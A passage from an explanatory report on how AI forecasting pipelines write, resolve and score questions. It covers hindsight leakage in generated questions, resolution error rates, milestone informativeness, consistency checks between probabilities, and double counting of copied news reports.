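
Dai and colleagues added altered versions of their questions that have the opposite answer, which balances the answers but leaves the questions just as specific. Better question writing helps somewhat. When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the four-option questions with a newer model and improved prompts, the classifier's accuracy fell to 55%, still more than twice the rate for guessing.

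Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, asked for a name or place, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, instead of offering fixed options. One model wrote three questions for each of about 248,000 articles, and another rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the answer. Over 40% of the questions it then selected contained the answer word for word, although the prompt had forbidden this. A rewriting step fixed or removed about 90% of these cases, and a search for the exact answer caught the rest. That search would miss a paraphrase, such as "the maker of Claude" in a question whose answer is Anthropic.

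These leaks can also harm training. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on questions with the leaks removed improved the model's forecasting.

News outlets also report some events late, and Chandak and colleagues give scientific breakthroughs as an example. If a laboratory posts a result in August and newspapers cover it in November, a model that writes a question from the November article may set the as-of date in October, when the answer was already public. For their final test, Chandak and colleagues had a model with web search look for the earliest date each answer was known.

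### How often do the answers turn out to be Yes?

A first check for these biases is to compare the share of Yes answers across question sets.

| Question set | Who wrote the questions | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch, late 2025 | Agents, before the events | 29% |
| FABench, March 2026 | Polymarket | 22% |
| FABench, March 2026 | Agents | 63% |
| FABench, July 2026, all | Mostly agents | 62% |
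| FABench, July 2026, technology | Mostly agents | 78% |

On the technology questions, a constant forecast of 78% would have a Brier score of 0.17. A model that expects every announced product to arrive on time would therefore score well without any insight into particular companies.

Hindsight cannot explain the whole difference, because the agents that wrote FABench's July questions could see the outcomes for some subjects, but for technology they could use only sources from before the as-of date. Chance could also account for much of the gap between 78% and 62%, since there were only 27 technology questions. Logical leakage may contribute too, because some deadlines fell at the end of 2026 and Wang and colleagues dropped questions they could not yet resolve.

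The base rate also depends on the type of question. Many of FABench's technology questions ask whether a planned release will happen. In the FutureSearch set, Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve No. A forecaster tuned on one of these sets would start from the wrong base rate on the other.

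### Benchmarks that never make the news

Paleka and colleagues point out that a company that has shut down gets little coverage, so a model working from later news will rarely write a question about its revenue that year. Someone writing questions in advance could easily have included one. The same bias probably affects AI benchmarks, although none of these studies measured it. Journalists report record scores, but seldom report that a score has stayed the same for six months or that a benchmark's maintainers have stopped updating it.

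Suppose there are 20 benchmarks in September, and systems pass a chosen threshold on eight of them by the end of November. The news covers all eight, but only two of the other 12. A model that writes one question per covered benchmark produces ten questions, eight of which resolve Yes. A forecaster who always says 80% gets a Brier score of 0.16 on these ten and 0.40 on the full list of 20. The forecaster would therefore look well calibrated in the backtest despite badly overestimating progress.

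A developer can avoid this by taking the list of benchmarks from a source that existed on the as-of date and setting every threshold by the same rule. Wang and colleagues do this for economic statistics, using the latest value published before the as-of date as the threshold. The developer would also need a rule for AI benchmarks that disappear, such as resolving the question as No if the last public score was below the threshold.

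### Writing questions about the real future

Questions about events that have not happened yet cannot contain hindsight. FutureSearch's system, which Bosse and colleagues described in January 2026, produced 1,499 such questions with deadlines up to 31 December 2025. The researchers resolved the questions in January, when the deadlines had passed and they could verify either a Yes or a No.

The system starts from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. For each one, an agent searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions. Without search, models wrote a question about whether a space mission would launch in 2025 after the organizers had moved it to 2026, and invented sources for the outcomes. A second agent adds background and resolution criteria. Three more agents then judge whether research would help answer the question, whether its terms are clear, and whether another agent could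 resolve it. A question needs the top rating from all three. After deduplication, about 11% of 14,073 candidates remained.

The prompt for the second agent asks it to define every important term, and warns that even "meeting" needs a definition in a question about whether two presidents will meet. Many common terms in AI questions are at least as vague:

| Term | How people could disagree | Wording that would settle it |
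|---|---|---|
| Released | Selected customers have access, but the public does not | Anyone in the United States can buy access on the developer's website |
| State of the art | The developer's own table puts the model first, but an independent test does not | The model is first on Kestrel's public leaderboard at noon UTC on 30 November |
| Autonomous | The system writes all the code, but a person restarts it after errors | Nobody gives the system any input between the start of the run and its final answer |

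Product names can be ambiguous too. FABench lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol as September releases, so the criteria for a question about "GPT-6" should specify whether a model with a longer name counts.

When a term is hard to define, the prompt suggests a measurable stand-in, such as counting missiles instead of defining "war". A pipeline could replace "autonomous AI researcher" with a score on a set of research tasks. This would make the question easier to resolve, but a system could reach the score without being able to do research autonomously.

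Questions about the same event often have slightly different rules. Wang and colleagues matched 21 of their questions to Polymarket contracts, and only two had identical rules. The others differed in the source that settles the outcome or in how they handle a postponement. A pipeline should check for such differences before comparing its forecast with a market price.

A pipeline that relies on a model to detect vague questions in advance will probably miss some. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) reports that models had limited success predicting which Polymarket questions would lead to a dispute, but ruled reliably and consistently on disputes that had already arisen.

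### How often do models record the wrong outcome?

Bosse and colleagues used three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro to resolve each question. On the 131 questions where the three disagreed, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion. The agents resolved 436 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and annulled five because they could not determine the outcome.

An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the agents had made four errors. They had recorded one Yes as a No and one No as a Yes, and had answered two questions that they should have annulled. The expert found that three of the 100 questions needed annulling, two because the named source did not publish the required data and one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

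Bosse and colleagues assumed at the outset that every error rate was equally likely, which in effect adds one imaginary error and one imaginary success to the sample. Their estimate of the resolution error rate is (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. Their estimate of the share of questions that need annulling is (3 + 1)/102, or 3.9%, with an interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. The headline figures of about 95% resolved correctly and 96% verifiable and unambiguous come from these estimates.

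About 8% of Metaculus questions have had to be annulled. Bosse and colleagues conclude that their system's questions match or exceed Metaculus's in quality, but 8% lies within the interval for their own estimate, so the sample doesn't establish that the system is better. When other expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the system's questions before resolution, they rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

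The errors were most likely when an agent had to establish that something obscure had not happened. Every newspaper would report a US attack on Greenland, so a lack of coverage is good evidence that it hasn't happened. It is much weaker evidence that a US agency hasn't added five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list, and the Gemini agents got that question wrong. Agents also struggled with sites, including many leaderboards, that load data only after a user fills in a form or clicks.

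Models can also struggle to find out what a page contained on a past date. For a question about grants listed on a government website by the end of December, the Gemini agents looked at the current page and relied on its "last updated" date. Claude Opus 4.5 either found archived copies or recognized that it could not verify the answer, depending on the prompt. A pipeline that tracks AI can avoid this problem by saving a copy of the leaderboard at each deadline.

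Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI, and they name AI development as a subject for future work. Error rates on AI questions may be quite different. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a test in which a single model correctly resolved 99.7% of sports questions but only 84–85% of questions on politics and cryptocurrency. Asking whether a system tops a leaderboard is similar to asking about a sports result, but deciding whether it worked "autonomously" requires the kind of judgment that makes political questions harder to resolve.

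### What a wrong outcome does to the score

Let e be the distance between a forecast and the true outcome, so that a forecast of 99% for an event that happens has an e of 0.01. The Brier score is e² if the resolver records the right outcome and (1 − e)² if it records the opposite. If it records the opposite for a random share η of questions, the expected score is

(1 − η)e² + η(1 − e)² = e² + η(1 − 2e).

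The last term is the average penalty for resolution errors. It is largest for forecasts that were confident and right. The table shows the effect of a 5% rate of resolution errors on four forecasters, each of whom always states the same probability and is right exactly that often.

| Stated probability | Brier score with correct outcomes | Brier score with 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.058 |
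| 90% | 0.090 | 0.122 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.218 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The most confident forecaster's score becomes almost six times as high, while the score of the one who always says 50% doesn't change. The errors also shrink every gap between these forecasters' scores by a fifth, so a developer needs more questions to tell the forecasters apart.

This calculation is too pessimistic for the FutureSearch questions, because only two of the four errors in the sample reversed the outcome. If 2% of outcomes were reversed, the 99% forecaster would score 0.029. At the 15% error rate for politics, the score would be 0.154.

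Random errors are especially harmful on questions about unlikely breakthroughs. If each breakthrough has a 1% chance of happening and the resolver reverses 5% of outcomes, it records a Yes on about 6% of the questions, and about five out of six of those recorded breakthroughs never happened.

Tuning a pipeline on such records also trains it to hedge. With 5% of outcomes reversed, the best forecast for an event with a true probability of 99% is about 94%. The best forecast is the same under the logarithmic score, but failing to hedge hurts the result more because the penalty for confident misses is heavier. For that score, Paleka and colleagues work out the best limits for a forecaster whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a 5% error rate, their formula limits forecasts to between 9% and 91%.

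An error can also make a forecaster look better if it affects both the forecast and the resolution. Suppose a headline wrongly reports that a system has passed 80% on Kestrel. The forecaster reads it and assigns 95%, and the resolver reads it and records a Yes. The pipeline then gets a Brier score of 0.0025 when the correct score is 0.90. Using a different model to resolve the questions helps only partly, because it may find the same headline, so the resolver should have to check the leaderboard itself.

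Checking a random sample of questions by hand avoids biasing the score. Checking only the questions on which a confident forecast turned out wrong would correct errors that hurt the score and leave those that helped it. Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes to check each question by hand, so checking 100 would take about 22 hours.

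## Do milestones written by a model say anything about the goal?

Even if a pipeline writes a clear question and records the right outcome, its user may learn little from the answer. Many of the events people most want to forecast, such as AI systems doing AI research without human help by 2035, are too far off to score now. Some pipelines therefore have a model write milestones, which are nearer events meant to signal progress towards the target. If the milestones work, a user can learn within months whether to raise or lower a ten-year forecast.

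A milestone is checkable if someone can establish whether it happened, and informative if the answer changes the probability of the target. "Will a major laboratory release a new model by 30 November?" is easy to check, but almost everyone expects a Yes, so the answer is unlikely to change that probability much. "Will AI get much closer to doing research?" would be informative, but there is no clear way to establish whether it happened.

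Language models are much better at writing checkable milestones than informative ones. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) compared milestones from eight models. A resolver could settle 94% of those from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, and 95% of those from Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's milestones were the least informative of the eight.

### The value of information

Dai and colleagues measure informativeness by the value of information, the average amount by which learning one event's outcome reduces uncertainty about another. For an event with probability x, they measure uncertainty by its entropy,

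H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit at 50%, 0.971 bits at 40% or 60%, and 0 when the outcome is certain. If the target now has probability p, the milestone has a chance q of being met, and the target's probability would become p₁ if it is met and p₀ if it is missed, then

value of information = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀).

Suppose the target is for an AI system to solve all 500 problems on Kestrel, an invented benchmark, by the end of 2030, and a pipeline gives this a 50% chance. Three possible milestones for 30 November 2026 might compare as follows.

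| Milestone | Chance it is met | Target if met | Target if missed | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system scores 80% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.029 bits |
| A system solves 499 problems | 2% | 98% | 49% | 0.017 bits |
| A major laboratory releases a model | 98% | 50.2% | 40% | 0.0006 bits |

For the top row, the calculation is 1 − 0.5 × 0.971 − 0.5 × 0.971 = 0.029. Solving 499 problems would almost settle the question, but it is so unlikely that its expected information is lower than that of the 80% milestone. The release milestone has about a fiftieth of the value of the 80% one.

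The difficulty is finding the probabilities. If the model that wrote a milestone also supplies them, it can make any milestone look valuable. Dai and colleagues used market prices instead.

### How CruxBench scores milestones

The targets were 293 resolved Polymarket questions, excluding sports, cryptocurrency and weather. For each target, every model received the same set of up to ten news articles and wrote one milestone due within a period of up to 30 days. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resolved the milestones. In a sample checked by hand, it got the outcome right for 97% of milestones and both the outcome and date right for 93%.

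Dai and colleagues then compared the target's average price in the 24 hours before the milestone resolved with its average price in the 24 hours after. If the price moved from p to p′, the milestone scored

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

The score is 0 if the price stays the same and positive if it moves in either direction. A move from 50% to either 60% or 40% scores 0.029 bits, the value in the table above. Milestones that nobody could resolve scored 0.

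Averaging the scores over many milestones estimates a model's average value of information, provided that prices have no predictable drift and that the milestones are what moved them. Dai and colleagues confirmed the first condition in their data but had to assume the second. A single score does not give a milestone's value of information, because the milestone was either met or missed and nobody can see what the price would have done otherwise.

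| Milestones from | Average score (bits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| Five older or smaller models | 0.009 to 0.012 | |
| A random moment | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 |

A price move from 50% to 55% scores about 0.007 bits, a move to 57.5% about 0.016, and a move to 71% about 0.13. Most milestones moved the price much less. The price changed by an average of 2.7 percentage points around Claude's milestones and 1.9 points at random moments, so a few large moves produced much of the score. One question, on whether the K-pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025, accounts for about 13% of GPT-5.4's total.

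Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing, and Dai and colleagues did not correct for testing eight models. When they used a noisier estimator based directly on entropy, no model had a significant lead. However, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so newer models may well write better milestones. No model could reach the hindsight score, because many of the largest price moves come from surprises.

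The method probably undervalues milestones that resolve No because the deadline passes and nothing has happened. About 64% of the milestones resolved No, many of them for this reason. If no system has come near 80% on Kestrel by 29 November, traders already expect a No, and the price barely moves the next day, even though the miss is informative, because traders learn of it gradually.

A cruder check avoids this problem by comparing the milestones' outcomes with the targets' outcomes. The published rates imply that, across all eight models, the target came true for 30% of the milestones that were met and 27% of those that were missed. For Claude Opus 4.6, it came true for 34% of the milestones that were met (34 of 99) and 24% of those that were missed (44 of 180). Neither difference is statistically significant. One weakness of this check is that some milestones make the target less likely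 when they are met, and in the average these cancel out milestones that make it more likely.

None of this directly tests milestones for distant AI targets. The CruxBench targets had all resolved by March 2026, within months of the milestones. Dai and colleagues also dropped a few markets that depended on AI leaderboards because their resolver could not easily get the data. A target for 2035 seldom has an active market whose price could be used the same way.

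### Similar milestones with different answers

Small differences in wording can change what a milestone measures. Dai and colleagues compared milestones that different models had written for the same target. Among very similar pairs in which both milestones named a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed in 84% of pairs and the milestones resolved differently in 24%.

One target was whether jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a milestone on whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect. They arrested two on 25 October, the market probability of a return rose from about 24% to 43%, and the milestone scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one on whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when traders already knew about the arrests, and the milestone scored 0.002 bits.

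The equivalent on Kestrel would be one milestone met when a laboratory announces a result of 80% and another met when the public leaderboard lists that result. CruxBench would score the leaderboard milestone lower, although it is more reliable evidence for anyone who missed the announcement. CruxBench therefore rewards early news, which is useful to a trader but matters less to someone tracking a ten-year target.

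Whether a milestone is met also depends on where its threshold is set. If the best system scores 79% on 30 November, a milestone set at 78% resolves Yes and one set at 80% resolves No, although the progress is the same. A pipeline can avoid this by recording the score itself and updating its forecast from that.

### Forecasting with a milestone's outcome

Dai and colleagues also tested whether milestones improve forecasts. Three smaller models forecast each target first from the news articles alone, then with a milestone and its eventual outcome added. With Claude Opus 4.6's milestones, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Milestones from all eight models improved the forecasts to some degree.

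This experiment gave the forecaster information from up to 30 days in the future, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Almost any relevant news from the following month would improve a forecast, but they did not compare the milestones with a randomly chosen piece of later news. Better evidence is that models whose milestones scored higher on the market measure tended to improve the forecasts more, with a correlation of 0.65.

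GPT-5.4 was an exception. It had the third-highest market score but only modestly improved forecasts. Many of its high-scoring milestones were about public announcements or statements of intent, which can move a market for a day even if they are weak evidence about the outcome. A pipeline that tracks AI could easily fill its list with such milestones because laboratories often announce plans.

### Do models know what their forecasts depend on?

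A pipeline could choose milestones by asking the model which facts would change its forecast. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can name these facts in advance. For each question, they compared the factors a model expected its forecasts to disagree on with the factual points on which the forecasts did disagree. They extracted those points by running many forecasts of the same event and comparing them in pairs.

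The researchers used 15 Metaculus events, with about 30 forecasts of each, and 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts of each. A model grouped items about the same fact, and the researchers calculated the share of groups that contained items from both lists. As a baseline, they kept the groups but randomly reassigned the items to the two lists.

| Factors | Shared groups | Shared groups after shuffling |
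|---|---|---|
| Basketball, named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus, named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Basketball, taken from one finished forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, taken from one finished forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The shuffled baseline is the overlap expected if both lists came from the same pool of factors. Factors named in advance overlapped far less than this, so they were systematically about other things. For example, before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model expected free throws to matter, but its forecasts differed over facts such as how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. Factors taken from a single finished forecast came much closer to the baseline.

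Part of the gap comes from vague factors. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific factors on the basketball games, the gap narrowed from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points, but only because the baseline fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%.

On Metaculus, the comparison was somewhat unfair because the model that named the factors had only the question, while the forecasters could search the web. When asked whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, some forecasters cited a rival's restructuring, which they had found through search. In the basketball test, the model had every report that the forecasters used, so missing information can't explain that gap. But most of the models were small, and Reber and colleagues counted every factor equally, including those that would hardly have changed the forecast.

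A factor can also be informative even if all the forecasts agree on it. If every forecast for Kestrel assumes that laboratories will keep increasing their computing power, that assumption won't appear among the disagreements, but a sudden halt would change every forecast. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust a model's account of what its forecast depends on, but it doesn't show that the milestones the model lists are uninformative. A pipeline could draw milestones from both lists.

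### Splitting a question into smaller ones

Smaller questions can also help before anyone knows their answers. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch had an agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 of their generated questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to forecast the main question. The average Brier score was 0.132 with subquestions and 0.141 without them.

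The 95% intervals overlap (0.115 to 0.149 and 0.122 to 0.161), but both methods answered the same questions, so a paired comparison is more informative. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, the subquestions helped in 94.4% of the samples. This is encouraging but falls just short of the 95% usually required for significance, even in a one-sided test.

The cause of the gain is also unclear. The subquestions brought extra research, most of it done two days after the main research. More searching alone might have produced as large a gain, but there was no comparison with an equal amount of extra research on the main question.

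Bosse and colleagues also split each Brier score into two parts, calibration error and how well the forecasts separate questions that resolve Yes from those that resolve No. With subquestions, calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but separation worsened slightly, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. The subquestions apparently made the probabilities more realistic without making the model better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. A simple statistical correction of the forecasts might have had a similar effect.

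This result is compatible with the weak scores in CruxBench, because a list of subquestions can make a model research a topic more thoroughly even if none of the answers would reveal much about the target.

### What does a count of met milestones measure?

A pipeline with a list of milestones can report how many have been met, as the AI 2027 tracker does for *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. People wrote these predictions, but a count of milestones written by a model would have the same problems. In a 2026 scorecard, the 53 predictions stood as follows.

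| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

According to the tracker's maintainer, 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 61% without the predictions that nobody can test yet, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well. If only confirmed predictions count, the share is 26%.

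The total also doesn't show a pattern that the maintainer considers important. Most capability predictions were running late, while several about security and government came true early. For example, the scenario expected a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's AI was due to.

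Overlapping milestones make a count even harder to interpret. Suppose a list has five milestones for Kestrel, at 72%, 74%, 76%, 78% and 80%, and five on unrelated subjects. A model that scores 81% on Kestrel meets half the list. If the author had written only one Kestrel milestone, at 80%, the same model would have met one in six. The count depends partly on how many milestones the author wrote for each subject.

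AI Futures Project ran into this problem when it graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario. If the scenario had Kestrel scores rising from 60% to 70% in six months, and the rise took nine, the pace would be 67% of the scenario's. Unlike a count of milestones reached, this measure distinguishes a milestone that is a week late from one that is years late.

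Seven of their 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power. When they counted each prediction separately, progress averaged 75% of the predicted pace, with a median of 84%. When they first combined the predictions within each category, the result was between 58% and 66%. They preferred the second method and summarized progress as roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They also judged most of the scenario's qualitative claims to be on pace, but noted that one, about how companies write rules for their models' behaviour, was already true when they published the scenario.

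The measured pace of progress can also change when nothing new has happened. The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was behind schedule mainly because the forecasters had revised their estimate for the starting point, early 2025. Revenue was easier to grade. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, and the prediction was $18 billion.

Unlike a count of milestones, a pace can at least suggest a date for the goal. The scenario has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. The authors calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The calculation assumes that the early milestones and the goal will be late by the same proportion, which one year of results cannot test.

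The AI Futures Project's own forecasts depend more on particular indicators than on the overall grade. In April 2026, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group cited faster growth in METR's time horizons. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's original model used time horizons to predict when an automated coder would arrive. The August update added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up work, and its forecasts became only slightly earlier.

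### Probabilities that contradict each other

A pipeline usually forecasts each milestone separately, so its probabilities can contradict each other. It might give a 45% chance that a system will reach 80% on Kestrel by 30 November and a 40% chance by 31 December. These can't both be right, because any system that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. Similarly, the chance of reaching 85% by a given date can't be higher than the chance of reaching 80%, since a system that reaches 85% must also have reached 80%.

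Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, measured such contradictions in a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. They started with 1,587 recent questions from ForecastBench and had Claude Opus 4.7 write related ones. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group and the reasoning behind them, then revise the probabilities. The table converts their squared errors for the top two rules into typical errors in percentage points.

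| Rule | Error before revision | Error after revision |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 22 points | 7 points |
| A full set of alternatives adds up to 100% | 47 points | 15 points |
| A broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one | 1.9 points per step | 0.3 points per step |

The revision also improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Removing contradictions doesn't guarantee such an improvement. Yuan and colleagues give the example of forecasts that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve, but if they are 40% and 30%, the change worsens the first forecast, which was already right.

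In their test, moving each group to the nearest consistent probabilities improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Averaging ten runs of the forecaster improved it by 6.6% and removed about half of the contradictions. The trained model did better because it could use the reasoning, and its gain fell to 2.7% without it. Platt scaling, which Alur and colleagues use to undo hedging, made the sums 28% less consistent.

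Most milestones have a looser connection to their target. Reaching 80% on Kestrel this year makes a perfect score by 2030 more likely but does not guarantee it. A different rule applies here, in the notation used above:

p = qp₁ + (1 − q)p₀.

Suppose a pipeline estimates that the target has a 40% probability overall, 60% if a milestone is met and 45% if it is missed, and that the milestone has a 50% probability of being met. By the law of total probability, the target's overall probability should be 52.5%. Using the pipeline's estimates, the milestone's value of information is −0.011 bits, although a true value of information can never be negative. A pipeline that ranks milestones by its own estimates should therefore first check that those estimates satisfy this law.

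Older models often broke this rule. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten such rules on models including OpenAI's o1-mini. They counted a violation when the contradiction was at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, o1-mini violated the rule above in 47% of cases. It violated the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100% in 58% of cases, and gave inconsistent answers to reworded versions of the same question in 56%.

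These checks don't require known outcomes, so they can be run on distant targets immediately. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 of these checks for questions that resolve by 2028. On questions with known outcomes, more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure of consistency. Some of this correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, and consistency on several individual rules had little or no correlation with accuracy.

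A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing anything. One that always gives 50% passes the checks on opposites, rewording, and milestones and targets. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, neither its accuracy nor its consistency on other rules reliably improved. A contradiction shows that at least one of a pipeline's probabilities is wrong, but consistency is only weak evidence that its forecast of a distant AI target is right.

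## How does one piece of evidence get counted several times?

A pipeline double counts evidence when it treats several reports that share an origin as independent. Its probabilities can then be too high even if they pass every consistency check. Double counting happens easily with news about AI, because a single number from a laboratory can reach a pipeline by many routes.

### One result, five reports

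Suppose a laboratory announces in October 2026 that an unreleased model scored 81% in an internal test on Kestrel, a benchmark made up for this example. Kestrel's public leaderboard doesn't list the result. A news agency writes a story from the announcement, and dozens of websites reprint it. A newsletter writer has a chatbot summarize the story. The maintainer of an AI tracker reads the newsletter and adds the result to the tracker. When the pipeline next forecasts whether any system will reach 80% on the leaderboard by 30 November, its search returns the announcement, the agency's story, a reprint, the newsletter and the tracker's entry.

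All five reports are based on one measurement. If the laboratory allowed five attempts at each problem and the leaderboard allows one, all five reports are misleading for the same reason. The pipeline can also cause a sixth report. If it publishes a higher forecast and the newsletter mentions that forecasters now expect a record, the next run may find that sentence and treat it as new evidence.

Suppose reports like this one point to the right answer 65% of the time, whichever answer is right. A pipeline that starts at even odds should multiply the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, which gives a probability of 65%. If it treats every copy as independent, it multiplies the odds by 1.86 again for each copy. The last column gives the expected Brier score when the true probability is 65%.

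| Copies treated as independent | Odds | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 65% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 6.4 to 1 | 86% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 22 to 1 | 96% | 0.32 |

With three copies, the pipeline already does worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25.

### What are partly dependent reports worth?

Many reports are only partly independent of each other. If Kestrel's maintainers test the laboratory's model themselves, they produce a new measurement, but a faulty problem in the benchmark would distort both their result and the laboratory's.

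A standard formula covers the cases in between. If k sources have errors with a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources. To see why, suppose each source gives an estimate whose error has variance σ². The average of k such estimates has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, while the average of n independent ones has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula. With ρ = 0 the sources are worth k, and with ρ = 1 they are worth one. As k grows, their worth approaches 1/ρ, so any number of sources with a correlation of 0.5 is worth less than two independent ones.

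According to Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, this result comes from a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler and assumes that errors are normally distributed with equal variance and that every pair of sources has the same correlation. News about AI rarely fits these assumptions. Two reprints of one story have a correlation close to 1, while the maintainers' own test might have a much lower correlation with either.

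Yes/no reports also break the assumption of normally distributed errors. Shao and colleagues calculated exactly how much evidence three agreeing yes/no reports provide when each is right 65% of the time. The last column converts their values into a probability, starting from even odds.

| Correlation | Worth by the formula | Exact worth | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.70 | 74% |
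| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 65% |

The formula is a good approximation here, though it slightly overstates the value of partly dependent reports. Most of the extra value comes from the second report. At a correlation of 0.3, the second report adds 0.53 times as much as an independent report would, and the third adds only 0.18 times as much.

### How much news is copied?

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out many of the near-copies.

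They also classified 150 of the matching pairs, using labels that an AI assistant drafted and the researchers partly checked. Of these pairs, 52 came from news-agency stories, 40 from sharing between outlets with the same owner, 22 from syndicated content and eight from press releases. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices. Removing such text eliminated most of the false matches but barely changed the 18.9%.

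The articles cover all kinds of news and predate modern chatbots, so the share could be quite different for AI news in 2026. Automatic rewriting is now easy, which has probably made copying more common and harder to detect.

### Do language models treat copies as confirmation?

Metales and colleagues gave four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. Because the people did not exist, the models had little evidence besides the reports in the prompt. The table shows the share of false claims the models accepted.

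| Model | One report | Three copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Three copies contain no more evidence than one report, so the first two columns should match. They differ widely for Llama 3.2 and phi4. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after a single report. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the copies made them more likely to accept claims in general.

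The note about the shared source should have returned each model's acceptance rate to its level for one report. The note barely affected Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false ones based on one report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was unreliable. A pipeline that labels reprints could therefore make such a model ignore a real result.

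The format of the information mattered too. When a table listed the original source of each copy, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 49% of the false claims and Llama 3.2 accepted 42%, both well below their rates with the note. The table, like the note, had no effect on phi4.

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small, with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. The results show that the error can be very large, but not how often current models make it.

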